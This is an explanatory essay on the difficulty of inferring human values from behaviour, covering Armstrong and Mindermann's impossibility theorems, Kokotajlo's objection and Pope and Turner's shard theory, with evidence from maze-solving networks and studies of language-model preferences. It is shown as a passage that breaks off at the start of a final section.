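# Shard theory and the problem of separating human values from human planning

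## Why behaviour and simplicity do not reveal what a person wants

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that tries to find out what people want, so that an AI system can act on it. Its main formal method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function. This function scores each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, that this inference has no unique answer when people may also plan badly. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not fix the problem. Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022, describes human values as many learned influences on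 decisions, each active in some contexts. It bears on Armstrong and Mindermann's result because that result assumes a single reward function and a planner that turns it into action, and shard theory assumes neither.

Nobody knows how to write down by hand a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so a natural approach is to infer it from the behaviour of people who do these things well. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Copying the behaviour directly would be easier, but a copy repeats the person's errors and may fail in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that has the reward function can plan better than the person did.

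Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour does not fully determine their reward function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every score changes no choice. Other reward functions fit all the behaviour seen so far and lead to different choices only in a new environment, so an observer can rule them out by watching the person in more environments. Human error is harder to deal with, because much of it is systematic. The usual remedy is to assume "noisy rationality", which means that the person makes some random slips but is more likely to take an action the better it is for them. This assumption accounts for random slips, but under it a mistake that someone makes every time looks like something the person wants.

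### Planners, and why any reward function fits

A shopper might take the long way round the supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle, but buy sweets whenever they are in it, such as when the detour is blocked. The shopper's policy, written π, specifies an action for every situation that could arise, including taking the detour at the junction and buying sweets in the aisle.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide what produces the policy into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner p maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer in their set-up already knows π completely, so further observation adds no information, and the only task left is to pick the right pair among the compatible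 ones.

Their Theorem 1 is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The one-line proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R, including one that rewards only buying sardines, so the shopper's behaviour is compatible with wanting nothing but sardines. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π does so under some reward function. Even if we assume the shopper is fully rational, some reward function makes both the detour and the purchase optimal.

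The authors call this proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They illustrate its practical consequence with a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of agents whose reward signal may be wrong. The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the total reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for R. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

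The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. It uses the reward function R with the widest gap between the highest total reward any policy can earn, M, and the lowest, m. If the assistant's policy earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R, the highest possible total is −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The assistant cannot rule out either R or −R from π alone.

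Any method that infers what a person wants must therefore rely on an assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as a bias, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They think people make such assumptions all the time, since the theorem applies to us too, yet we agree fairly well when we judge one another's wishes and lapses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents the 2018 result as still current and concludes that methods using behaviour alone have to make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

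In two recent papers, what can be inferred about a person's values depends on what is assumed about their planning. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes one reward function throughout and planners that differ only in how many steps ahead they look. It could fit the shopper's behaviour with long foresight at the junction and short foresight in the aisle, and would then infer that the shopper wants health. None of its planners is biased by guilt. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe someone who is still learning to act well. If they assume only that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, they can recover just the learner's favourite action in each situation. A learner who always takes the same action may care about that action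 alone, or may find all actions equally good. If they assume instead that the learner settles into noisy rationality with a known amount of noise, they can recover how much the learner values every action, up to a fixed offset. They add that this second model does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Simple pairs that explain nothing

A preference for simplicity looks more neutral than an assumption about human rationality, which is open to dispute. It also solves a similar problem in other fields. For example, infinitely many curves pass through a set of points, and we pick a simple one. Formally, an object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a simplicity prior gives more weight to planner-reward pairs with shorter programs. One might hope that the sensible pair has a shorter program than contrived pairs such as the sardine lover's.

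Armstrong and Mindermann show that some contrived pairs are about as short as a pair can be. They build three of these degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly and contain no sensible account of values:

- The indifferent planner, which returns π for every input, with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner, which takes whatever action scores highest at that moment, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
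- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the lowest-scoring action, with the negative of that same reward function.

Once π is available, each degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions. The greedy planner needs a loop and a comparison, and the anti-greedy version needs two minus signs as well. Proposition 7 makes this precise. By definition, applying the planner in the shortest compatible pair to its reward function yields π. A few more instructions then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π, so each is longer than the shortest pair by at most the length of those instructions.

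The fourth construction, in Proposition 8, negates both the planner and the reward function. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then acts as p would. The two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Every compatible pair, including the sensible one, therefore has a counterpart that fits the behaviour equally well and has nearly the same length, but has the opposite reward function.

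Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 encodes the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters. To exclude such cases, the paper calls a language "c-reasonable" if the conversions just described never add more than c bits to a pair, and "reasonable" if c is small by ordinary judgement. This condition is easy to meet, since negation and loops are short in any language a programmer would choose, but the paper gives no figure for c.

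Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as π itself. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner does not help either, because the degenerate pairs already have one or the other. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex removes all three pairs, but one can get around this by dividing the situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each. Machine-learning engineers usually enforce simplicity by regularisation, a penalty on complicated models, and the proofs do not cover every such penalty. Rohin Shah called the argument suggestive for regularisation when he introduced *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plainer statement of the result.

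### Six readings of the shopper

For the shopper the pairs look like this. The scores in the last three rows are illustrative; any action not listed scores 0.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Where the shopper goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | Nowhere |
| Greedy | 1 for the detour at the junction, 1 for buying in the aisle | Takes the highest-scoring action | Nowhere |
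| Double negation of the greedy pair | −1 for the detour, −1 for buying | Takes the lowest-scoring action | Everywhere |
| Wants health, yields to temptation | −1 for buying, −0.1 for the detour | Looks ahead well and foresees the lapse, but gives way in the aisle | Buying |
| Wants sweets, misled by guilt | 1 for buying, −0.1 for the detour | Looks ahead well, except that guilt decides at the junction | The detour |
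| Sign flip of the health reading | 1 for buying, 0.1 for the detour | Reverses the reward, then plans as in the health reading | The detour |

All six readings produce the same trip through the supermarket, but they imply very different things about how an assistant should help. On the health reading, it should help the shopper stay out of the aisle, and on the guilt reading, it should fetch the sweets. On the greedy reading, it should keep the shopper doing exactly what they do now forever.

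In the last row, the sign flip has nearly the same reward function as the guilt reading, which is an ordinary thing to believe about a person. This is surprising because one expects a sign flip to describe someone who ruins their own life on purpose. The two planners still differ a great deal, because given some other reward function, one would plan sensibly and the other would plan backwards. But the shopper has only one policy, and no observation shows what the planner would have done if the shopper had wanted something else.

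It is easy to rule out individual reward functions. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested testing them against his own behaviour. He had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which already counts against the flipped reward functions and the empty one. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but he worried about how many others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Supplying enough information to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The reader replied that such tests rule out many bad candidates at once, and Armstrong wanted to see the tests stated formally before trusting them. Neither had a worked-out set of constraints.

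### What the paper proves and what it argues

Given a reasonable language, Propositions 7 and 8 prove that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair and that the sign flip is within c bits of the sensible one. They do not prove that a simplicity prior prefers the degenerate pairs. The usual prior halves a candidate's weight for every extra bit, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. If the sensible pair were the shortest, it could still have far more weight than pairs that count as "comparable" in complexity.

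Closing that gap requires the sensible pair to be well above the minimum complexity, which the paper proposes as Conjecture 9. The paper states that it cannot prove this, since a formal definition of "sensible" would already come close to solving the problem, but it offers three arguments for it.

The sensible pair must include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that describes such a person accurately must specify the size of this effect, and of every other bias, in every situation. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall from the best action is trivial to specify, because it is zero everywhere in two of them and constant in the third.

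The second argument is that a particular split into wants and biases contains information that is not in the person's policy, because it also reflects who makes the split. American and Indian subjects explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to a standard puzzle on risky choice is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects how people describe their own values. The last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, without success.

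### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these three arguments fail because they needed to show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest program that generates the policy π. A pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate a policy. The paper therefore had to exclude the possibility that the intended pair is the simplest generator of π, which he named the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. The degenerate pairs all contain π. If the shortest way to write π is to write the intended planner and apply it to the intended reward function, then each degenerate pair contains the intended pair plus a wrapper, and is slightly longer.

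He also thought the argument proved too much, because the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people conclude. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions, which has the same form as a planner acting on a reward function. Degenerate explanations are easy to build in physics too. The initial conditions can be an empty void, with a single law specifying that the actual history then happens, or they can be the whole history, with laws that do nothing. The true laws are complicated, they contain information that the bare history lacks, and physicists have not finished finding them.

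Armstrong, who regards the split into planner and reward as a stance one takes towards an agent, answered that physicists face a different task. He compared predicting the world to working out an agent's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, a physicist would then be done, but someone who wants to know a person's values would still have to split the policy into planner and reward. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and for that they need to separate laws from conditions even if they already know everything that did happen.

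Armstrong's main reply about length was that the intended pair of planner and reward function contains information about bias. The pair determines both the policy and a bias function, which measures how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Any program for the pair must contain enough information to specify both, so it is longer than the program for the policy unless there is a short way to compute the bias function from the policy, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo said that this begged the question, because on his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already uses the planner and the reward function, so the bias function adds almost no length.

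Armstrong's other answer was the sign flip, which holds whether or not Conjecture 9 is true. Kokotajlo objected that any theory in any field has a doubly negated version, so this argument too would make simplicity useless everywhere. Armstrong seems right on this point. Two physical theories that differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs make the same predictions, so picking the wrong one does no harm. But a system that goes on to maximise R would pursue the opposite of what the person wants if it picked the wrong sign. Simplicity may favour one version by the few bits needed to encode the minus signs, but nothing guarantees that it favours the right one.

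The exchange ended with Armstrong and Kokotajlo still disagreeing about the burden of proof. Armstrong said that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but that someone would have to produce it, and that the failure to find one so far counts as evidence against it. Kokotajlo maintained that the paper had not ruled out his hypothesis. Conjecture 9 seems plausible but remains unproved.

He did not believe the hypothesis himself. Another participant had said it would be astonishing if a reward function in people's heads really drove what they do. If none does, the shortest program for the policy is probably not a planner-reward pair, and the shortest pair may well be a degenerate one that just wraps that program. Kokotajlo similarly expected better theories of the mind to trace behaviour to many components that do not automatically divide into planner and reward. People would then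 have to argue about which components an AI system should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass.

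## What shard theory puts in place of a reward function and a planner

Pope and Turner's shard theory is one attempt to describe such components. Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of their work, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Enough repetition produces a learned influence that the theory calls a shard, in this case a friendship shard.

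### How a baby comes to value juice

The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch, with the genome supplying the broad architecture and a few reflexes but almost no knowledge or preferences. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which machine-learning researchers call self-supervised learning. This gradually builds a world model, an inner picture of where things are and what leads to what. The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Simple inborn circuits produce reward for things like sugar on the tongue, and the thoughts and actions that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations.

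Pope discussed these assumptions on the podcast AXRP (2023) and added some qualifications. Infants probably have an inborn tendency to look at faces, which affects what they learn about. Things that reliably come before a reward become rewarding themselves, like the sound a trainer makes before giving a dog a treat.

In Pope and Turner's main example, which they offer as speculation, a baby learns to value juice. She happens to grab a pouch within reach and sips from it while hungry. The sugar triggers reward, and her brain strengthens the computations that came just before. This gives her a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of her, but no way yet to get one that is behind her.

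Once her world model can represent juice that is out of sight, the reflex can develop further. One day she turns round, sees the pouch and grabs it. The reward also strengthens turning round in situations where her world model places juice behind her. By then she has learned to predict the effects of her own movements, so she needs little more learning to acquire a rule such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it", which is already a crude form of planning.

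Other rewards have produced other shards, perhaps one for the company of a friendly adult. A baby who kept turning between the adult and the juice would get neither, so she learns to stick to a plan. Pope and Turner call the process that settles such conflicts "bidding". The juice shard pushes for plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and it does so in ways that have led to juice before.

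The shard pushes for juice rather than for reward itself, because reward strengthens only the computations that helped to bring it about, and those involved the idea of a juice pouch. The baby had no thought of the form "this will activate my sugar circuit", so reward could not strengthen one. This argument depends on what the learner can think about at the time. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), a sympathetic appraisal, describes how an artificial agent with a strong curiosity bonus might learn that it has a reward register, experiment with it, and end up caring about it.

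### Bids and grades

A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. Pope and Turner give two reasons why a value is a different type of thing. First, a value pushes thought and action in some direction while a plan is still forming, whereas a utility function grades plans. Second, the strength of a value varies with context, whereas a utility function gives an outcome the same grade whatever the person is thinking about.

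Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, describes a candy shard that might contain a few thousand small rules, or subshards. One might direct the planning machinery towards getting candy when hunger is above 50, blood sugar is below 6 and the half-formed plan makes candy obtainable. Another might make a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy". Deleting the salivation rule or adjusting the thresholds would not stop the person valuing candy in the ordinary sense. The subshards don't have to rank all possible futures by how much candy they contain. Turner calls maximising a value, taken literally, a "type error" because the shard contains no quantity to maximise.

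He admits that the complaint is partly pedantic. People who talk of maximising their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about, which makes sense on any theory. The argument from context also counts only against a utility function that attaches fixed scores to outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward function scores actions situation by situation, so it can score the detour higher in one place and sweets higher in another. It still fits the shard picture badly, because the context that activates a shard includes hunger, memories and half-formed plans.

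Shard theory includes planning. The baby learns a planner, and adults use theirs all the time. But Pope and Turner reject the idea of a planner that could take in any goal and search for ways to achieve it without already favoring some of them, because shards supply much of the heuristic that guides the search. In the interview, Pope said that people's values influence both which plans come to mind and which of those plans they prefer. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, without first thinking of an explosion that throws her body clear and rejecting it for scoring badly.

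The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that many plans come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. He asked whether there was a structural difference between the part of this process that reflects values and the part that does not. Pope answered "Sort of", and described a difference that lay mostly in which parts of their planning people approve of, in themselves and in each other. Most people would happily take a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but not one that stopped them being a good person. This separates the parts of planning that people want to keep from the parts they would give up, but it does not give values and planning separate places in the brain.

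Under shard theory, behaviour that would count as a bias if a person had a single fixed goal may simply be what their shards produce in the context they are in.

### The shopper's two shards

The shopper who avoids the sweets aisle but buys sweets once inside it is a good test case. Suppose the shopper has a sweets shard and a health shard, and the more active shard determines what the shopper does. The numbers are illustrative.

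| Where the shopper is | Sweets shard | Health shard | What the shopper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance, choosing a route | 0.2, bids for the aisle | 0.6, bids for the detour | Takes the detour |
| In the aisle | 0.9, bids for buying | 0.6, bids for walking on | Buys sweets |

The health shard is equally active in both places. The sweets shard is weak at the entrance, where the shopper can't see any sweets, and strong when they are in view. Neither shard miscalculates, and the table doesn't show which one the shopper "really" wants to win.

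Economists often describe reversals like this as steep discounting, in which the person has a stable liking for sweets and for health but gives too much weight to whatever is close in time. That description assumes a fixed goal, a discount rate and an error to correct. On the shard account, there may be no discount rate in the shopper's head for an observer to infer. The shopper chooses sweets when they are near because the shard for sweets grew in situations where the shopper could see, smell and reach them.

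Shard theory leaves open how bids combine, so the rule that the stronger bid wins is an addition to it. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes one proposal in which bids are scores that determine the probability of each action, so that a lead of d gives odds of e to the power d. With the numbers in the table, the shopper would take the detour 60% of the time and buy sweets in the aisle 57% of the time. If every activation were ten times larger, those figures would be 98% and 95%. The same shards can therefore describe someone with firm habits or someone who chooses almost at random, depending on the rule for combining bids.

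Shard theory has no formal definition of a shard, and its informal one leaves out some of what an agent learns. By that definition, shards contain only computations that were useful for getting reward. But according to the appraisal, reinforcement also strengthens useless actions that come just before a reward, so an agent will have learned habits that belong to no shard. The definition gives no way to predict what an agent's shards will contain. Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

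The idea of bidding is not new either. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions handle behaviours such as fleeing and tracking prey. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. Earlier models of the mind as a collection of subagents also included bids shaped by past reinforcement. Some critics complain that shard theory renamed old ideas, making the existing research harder to find. The overlap does little harm here, and the lamprey makes the simple rule in the table seem less arbitrary. But because other theories also include bidding, evidence for it does not by itself support Pope and Turner's more distinctive claim that crude rewards and learning within one lifetime produce human values.

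### Evidence from people and animals

Pope and Turner support that claim mainly by using it to explain familiar facts about people. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a distant child. On their account, the rewards that made people care about children came mostly from children they could see, so a visible child activates the resulting shard more strongly. They give a similar explanation for why Turner feels more like making plans with friends when he is already with them.

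Such explanations are easy to find when one knows the answer in advance. The theory's proponents try to show that it cannot explain just anything by inventing a false finding, that people become timid near tall sunflowers, and noting that no plausible history of reinforcement would produce it. This check is reasonable but weak, since hardly any theory of psychology would predict timidity near sunflowers. Direct experiments are difficult because each person's shards depend on their own past. The theory's assumptions are easier to challenge. If the brain did no reinforcement learning, for example, the juice story would be wrong.

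*Shard theory – is it true for humans?* (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what is known about conditioning, in which an animal or person learns to associate a cue or an action with what follows. It also finds that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning, which may make values less tied to the situations in which they formed.

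The most common objection, which Filan raised in the interview, is that twins who grow up in different families still share many preferences, which is surprising if the genome specifies none. Pope replied that he expects roughly half of the variation in most traits to be genetic, but that the genes work indirectly. Someone whose genes make sugar more rewarding is more likely to grow up liking sweets. He called religiosity one of the harder cases, and suggested that genes might influence it by affecting how rewarding it is to feel awe. Heritable values are therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory is also harder to refute, because one can imagine a suitable reward circuit for almost any heritable trait.

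In one experiment, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had only ever given them unpleasant experiences. Pope thinks that the genome provides one circuit that learns to predict saltiness and another that makes predicted saltiness attractive when the body lacks salt. If so, past reinforcement does not fully determine what an animal will pursue, and the genome can redirect behaviour using concepts that the animal has learned.

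### Evidence from artificial networks

Researchers can look inside an artificial network, which makes it a better place to search for shards. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied a small network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the network went for either the cheese or the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven channels, or groups of artificial neurons, that tracked where the cheese was, and they could steer the network towards a square by editing these channels.

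Their score for this control measures how likely the network is to follow the path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. The network is close to what shard theory describes, because it has two goals that compete depending on context, and one of them is spread over many partly redundant circuits. But this was one small network, and even there the researchers found only some of the circuits for one goal.

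Large language models are a less direct test, since developers train them mostly to predict text and only partly with reinforcement learning. The main evidence against context-bound values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), in which researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Larger models contradicted themselves less often, and a single utility function predicted their choices better. The results held when the researchers rephrased or translated the questions.

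In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task around the question, not its wording. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The ranking of 50 outcomes hardly moved, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. The most capable model was the most sensitive to context.

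This is roughly what one would expect from shards, but a model with stable preferences could also produce it by adjusting its answer to what it predicts the reader of a school essay wants. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also reports that cues in the context changed the choices of all 12 models tested, and that neither scale nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. But only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the change in sensitivity to an option's features that a theory of human choice predicts. Sensitivity to context is therefore not enough to show that a model decides as people do.

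*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models that prefer A to B also prefer an improved version of A to B. The study used 100 ladders of seven statements, each better than the one below, and compared every statement with 30 others. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often as the ones below it. Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5% of the comparisons, and larger models did not do better. The test is strict, since one dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, and in most cases the choice rate still rose overall from the bottom of the ladder to the top. The failures are evidence against a precise utility function, but shards are only one of many things that could produce them.

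A preference might also guide choices in one setting and have no effect in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. An agent that used one utility function for everything should have worked harder for outcomes it preferred, at least if it believed the sponsor would fund them. A utility function therefore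 seems able to summarise a model's choices well without driving the rest of its behaviour.

### Do shards merge into one utility function?

Even if people start out with shards, they may not keep them. One commenter on Turner's essay argued that shards dominate only in immature minds. In his example, a child who works hard at school has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes him cakes and nobody checks on him. The habits that kept him working no longer fit, but he can notice that he values hard work, adopt it as an explicit goal, and plan around the new distractions before they arise. Similarly, someone might bet that they can sleep in a haunted house because they never pictured spiders there, so their aversion to spiders never activated. If they know that they dislike spiders, they can check the plan for them first. The commenter expected a sufficiently intelligent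 agent to make all its values explicit in this way and combine them into one utility function, which might look very different from the shards it started with.

Another commenter replied that there is no separate planner to take over from the shards. In his view, planning is what happens when shards act on imagined situations and the results feed back in as new input. The child can adopt hard work as a goal only because some existing shard bids for doing so, and checking a plan for spiders is useless unless something in the person objects to them. He also doubted that agents would want to compile their values. A person who values time with their family would be unlikely to spend years ranking all possible worlds before going to see them.

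Turner accepts more of the objection than this. He expects many kinds of shard-based minds to settle into something that maximises a utility function, because shards that keep interfering with each other all end up worse off. For example, someone who cares about dogs and diamonds, and who daydreams about dogs at work, may end up with fewer of both. But he thinks the shards would adopt the utility function to make trade-offs between them, and would reject any function whose results they could foresee and disliked. However, shards need not be clever, and they could agree on a function with consequences none of them had predicted.

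The dispute matters more for future AI systems than for people today. The commenter who predicted that shards would merge agreed that no human's shards have fully merged yet, and that nobody's brain therefore contains the finished utility function.

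## Whether the shard account escapes the impossibility result

If nobody's brain contains a finished utility function, perhaps Armstrong and Mindermann only proved that observers cannot find something that was never there. The argument would go like this:

1. The result is about recovering the planner-reward pair behind a person's behaviour.
2. People contain no such pair.
3. Failing to recover something that does not exist is no loss.

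If all three statements hold, the result is no obstacle to learning what people value. One reader of Armstrong's posts came close to this argument, comparing fitting people to the planner-reward model to hammering a square peg into a round hole. The same reader added that the model does fit people in one sense, because it can be made to fit anything, and most of the argument's problems come from this flexibility.

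### What the theorems need

Armstrong and Mindermann write as though each person has a real reward function. Their abstract contrasts "the true decomposition" with others that lead to high regret, and they introduce the planner as whatever connects a person's reward function to their actions. Their warning about regret depends on this assumption, because any policy has high regret under some reward function, and that is worrying only if the function might be the person's own.

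Theorem 1 covers every policy and every reward function, and its proof uses nothing about where the policy came from. Propositions 7 and 8 mention a human policy, but their proofs would work equally well for a policy copied from a random table. These results also cover shards that respond to context. The paper defines a policy as depending only on the current state, but notes that the state can encode the person's whole history and that the set-up can imitate random policies. The results therefore apply to a shopper who chooses differently after skipping breakfast, or whose shards bid somewhat erratically.

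Even Conjecture 9, which holds that the reasonable pair is well above the minimum complexity, does not assume that a true pair exists. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and people make those judgements whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to them. The opening statement of the argument is therefore too narrow, because the result applies whether one is looking for the true pair or for one that people would find reasonable.

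Methods that do recover a reward function depend much more on its existence than the impossibility result does. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2024) examines how to infer a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. It finds flaws in the usual assumption that people prefer the stretch with more total reward, and proposes that they prefer the one that departs less from optimal decisions. The paper proves that if they do, infinitely many choices are enough to identify the reward function. But the proof assumes that a reward function generated the choices. If people have no reward function, the proof does not apply to them, while Theorem 1 still does. The shard account is therefore a bigger problem for some of the proposed ways around the impossibility result than for the result itself.

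### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong agrees that the planner-reward pair is not a natural fact about people, so the participant in the 2019 exchange who said it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads was not contradicting him. Armstrong sets out his view most fully in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he argues that an agent's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose.

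The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for a Go-playing program and badly for planets. Armstrong's "preference stance" allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to find out what the agent prefers so that one can satisfy those preferences.

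People take this stance towards each other by instinct, through the same capacity for empathy that once led them to see an angry god in a thunderstorm. Because this capacity is similar in everyone, they mostly agree on the results, and preferences come to feel like part of the world. An AI system without that capacity could watch all the world's video feeds, predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong adds that it would not be wrong.

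A commenter called Veedrac thought the sign flip showed something about mathematical functions, not about physical people. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. On this view, reward functions are like temperature scales. A scale can give larger numbers to hotter things or to colder things, and neither kind is much simpler, yet some things really are hotter than others. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in people. He was content with preferences in a subjective sense, which people can define using empathy and self-reflection.

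The direction of the temperature scale is a convention, but anyone can check, without choosing a scale, that heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one. For preferences to be objective in the same way, Veedrac's argument still needs some fact about people that distinguishes wanting a thing from wanting to avoid it. Behaviour cannot be that fact, because it is the same on both readings. Veedrac pointed to the emotional state of liking something, which is at least the right sort of candidate because it is inside the person.

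Armstrong's view also explains why failing to recover something that does not exist can be a loss. He wanted the pair in order to tell an AI system what to satisfy. An AI assistant in the supermarket must still either fetch the sweets or help the shopper avoid them, whatever the shopper's brain contains.

### A reward function made of bids

One can build a natural-looking planner-reward pair for a person made of shards, such as the shopper, from the shards' bids. Neither Armstrong and Mindermann nor Pope and Turner work this out, but their definitions allow it. The reward for each action is the sum of the bids for it at that place. Only one shard bids for each action here, so the rewards are the bids themselves, which lie between −1 and 1, as Armstrong and Mindermann require. With many shards, a total could fall outside that range, but one could divide every total by the same number without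 changing any choice.

| Where the shopper is | Action | Sum of bids | Sum of bids minus the highest sum there |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance | Take the detour | 0.6 | 0 |
| At the entrance | Take the aisle | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| In the aisle | Buy sweets | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the aisle | Walk on | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The greedy planner, which takes whatever scores highest at that moment, picks the detour at the entrance and buys sweets in the aisle, as the shopper does. If the bids set probabilities by the exponential rule described earlier, a noisily rational version of the same planner fits the shopper's behavior, because noisy rationality uses the same formula.

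If the summed bids are treated as rewards, the shopper always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Over the whole trip, however, the detour earns 0.6, while entering the aisle and buying sweets earns 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. An assistant that maximised total reward would send the shopper down the aisle.

The last column avoids this because everything the shopper does earns 0 and everything else earns less, so no other trip could do better. Under this pair, none of the shopper's choices is a mistake, even in the long run, so the assistant should leave the shopper alone. Both columns come from the same bids, so an observer who knew the exact strength of every bid would still have to choose between the columns. One could also flip the signs in either column, as with any other pair.

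Turner accepts that behaviour can nearly always be described after the fact as maximising some reward function, but he objects that such descriptions predict badly. Many reward functions that fit a network's behaviour in training would send it somewhere absurd in a new maze, such as the bottom-left corner. This is a good reason to prefer shard theory as an account of how agents will behave, but it does not affect the impossibility result, because the observer in that result already knows the whole policy.

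### Alice's two programs

A better argument for shard theory is that the theory draws on more than behaviour. CHAI's summary defines shards partly by their origin, as influences formed by reinforcement events. Someone looking for a person's shards would therefore study the person's brain and past, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows neither.

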